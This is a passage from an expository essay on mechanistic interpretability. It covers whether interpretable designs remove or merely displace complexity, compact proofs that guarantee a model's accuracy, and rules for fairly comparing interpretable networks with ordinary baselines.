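The table of sums modulo 59 illustrates the difference between removing complexity and moving it. It has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries of log₂(59), or about 5.9, bits each, so the table takes about 20,500 bits. A designer could move it into an encoder and add a readable layer of 59 named answers. That layer would be trivial, but the whole network's description would be slightly longer than the table alone. Replacing the table with the rule "add, then take the remainder" would remove complexity, reducing the total to perhaps a few hundred bits.

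The interpretation cost is necessary because a short description can be harder to read. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand it. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is short and true but not detailed enough, so Gauderis and colleagues require a description from which the reader could reconstruct what each component does.

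Their framework is theoretical. The interpretation cost depends on what a reader already knows, and they largely leave open how to measure that cost. Bushnaq and colleagues also leave open what kind of description should be as short as possible. But their method for splitting a model's weights puts whatever the simple pieces leave out into a remainder term, which an auditor should count as unexplained.

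An explanation can also look short because it covers one input at a time. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small might have 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Naming each active feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so all 65 take about 1,400 bits. Listing the layer's 768 values, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. But the reader also needs the dictionary that defines the features, and its 25,000 × 768 entries take about 134 million bits. The dictionary has to be sent only once, so it adds few bits per token over a long text, but a person who wants to understand the layer still has to learn what is in it.

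### Proofs as a test of understanding

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy for it. Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A good explanation should let us guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst case, so displaced complexity weakens the guarantee.

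Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The table gives averages for three proofs. "Unexplained values" are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully.

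| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Unexplained values | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Intermediate | The network's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Short | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that its account of the network is correct. The short proof is harder to judge. It guarantees an accuracy 30 points below the true one, but not all of that gap represents hidden computation, because the guarantee also depends on how the proof adds up errors. A proof of the same length that added them up more crudely guaranteed only 34.9%.

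Worst-case errors also accumulate. Suppose ten unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.3, but a proof must allow for 1.0. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof will fail even though the network will usually be right. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle to short proofs.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of how networks with one hidden layer learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Neither of the two explanations published earlier led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. A fuller explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The other networks may work differently, or the proof may be too loose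 for them.

Yip and colleagues explained the neurons in their addition networks as estimating the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. In the network they studied most closely, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. Their proof, which did not require checking every input, guaranteed only an upper bound of 48% to 70% on the error. This bound is informative, but it leaves most of the network's precision unexplained.

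*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applied the approach to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers. The guarantee was vacuous for the full model but not for a single block of neurons. Much of the difficulty came from several features acting on the same neuron. With a penalty on such interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that all the features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Stronger penalties made the full set of features less accurate.

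All these networks are much smaller than the models people usually want to audit, and most of them learned tasks with an exact mathematical rule. No one can list every possible photograph, so a proof about an image classifier would have to cover a fixed test set. Running the network on that set usually takes little compute, so the proof would be useful for checking an explanation rather than for measuring accuracy.

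### Rules for a fair comparison

Since no measure of total complexity works for large networks, claims that a design is simpler depend on comparisons with an ordinary network that performs equally well. If the interpretable model is less accurate than the original network, it should be compared with a smaller ordinary network that matches its accuracy, because that network may be simpler too. Two models can have the same average accuracy and fail on different inputs, so the comparison should also include rare and difficult cases.

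Both models should learn from the same data. A concept model is trained on concept labels that an ordinary classifier doesn't use, and those labels can improve its accuracy. The auditor can separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the design by training the ordinary network to predict the concepts as a second task, without making its main prediction depend on them.

Judging neurons only by their strongest activity can miss important computation. In the addition networks, one frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs. But an account based on that frequency alone explained 86% of the variation in the output scores, while a rival formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a much weaker second frequency, which helps on the sums where the main one provides almost no signal.

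Deciding whether complexity was removed or moved also requires several training runs and several model sizes. Yip and colleagues found that in 100 of their 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as their explanation requires. A researcher who had trained only one network could have found either a perfect match or a clear exception. Model size matters because SoLU's gain in readable neurons almost disappeared in the largest model.

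The comparison needs a control with nothing to find, such as an untrained network of the same shape or one trained on shuffled labels. The auditor applies the same extraction method, labelling procedure and pass mark to the control. If raters find clear meanings in 30% of an untrained network's units, a score of 40% for the new design is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Readers should also spend the same effort on both models. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and work out its output for a given input. Whether a model meets that standard depends on how many parts it has as well as how clear each one is. At two minutes per unit, the limit for the SoLU raters, reading a circuit of 11,000 units would take about 370 hours. The effort should include understanding the inputs to the readable part.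 *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that reading a model piece by piece requires interpretable inputs, which rules out some models with highly engineered features. A short weighted sum of concept scores fails this requirement if nobody knows what the scores respond to.

Once these conditions hold, the result depends on what happened outside the readable part:

| Performance | Unread part, compared with the baseline | Conclusion |
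|---|---|---|
| Equal | No more complex | The design removed complexity |
| Equal | More complex | The design moved at least some of it |
| Lower | No more complex | The design may have removed only abilities |
| Equal | Not measured | The claim is undecided |

Most published comparisons belong in the last row. Even crude counts of parameters or components for the whole model are better than figures for the readable part alone.

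### When partial readability is enough

A model can be useful even if its encoder is as complicated as before, as long as a person can check the readable values without trusting the encoder. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: yes" can look for the bone spur on the x-ray and correct the model if it is wrong. With a concept like "is species 17", a user can check only the answer itself.

Checking and correcting still have the limits described earlier, because the encoder may have used other evidence and a correction may delete leaked information that the final layer depends on.

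Narrow questions also need less explanation. Rao shows that an explanation of a model's behaviour in one region of inputs can be much simpler than one of the whole model. A bank that wants to know which changes would reverse one loan decision may need only a few weights accurate near that applicant. But a regulator who wants to rule out a hidden dependence on ethnicity for every applicant also needs to know about the unread part of the model.
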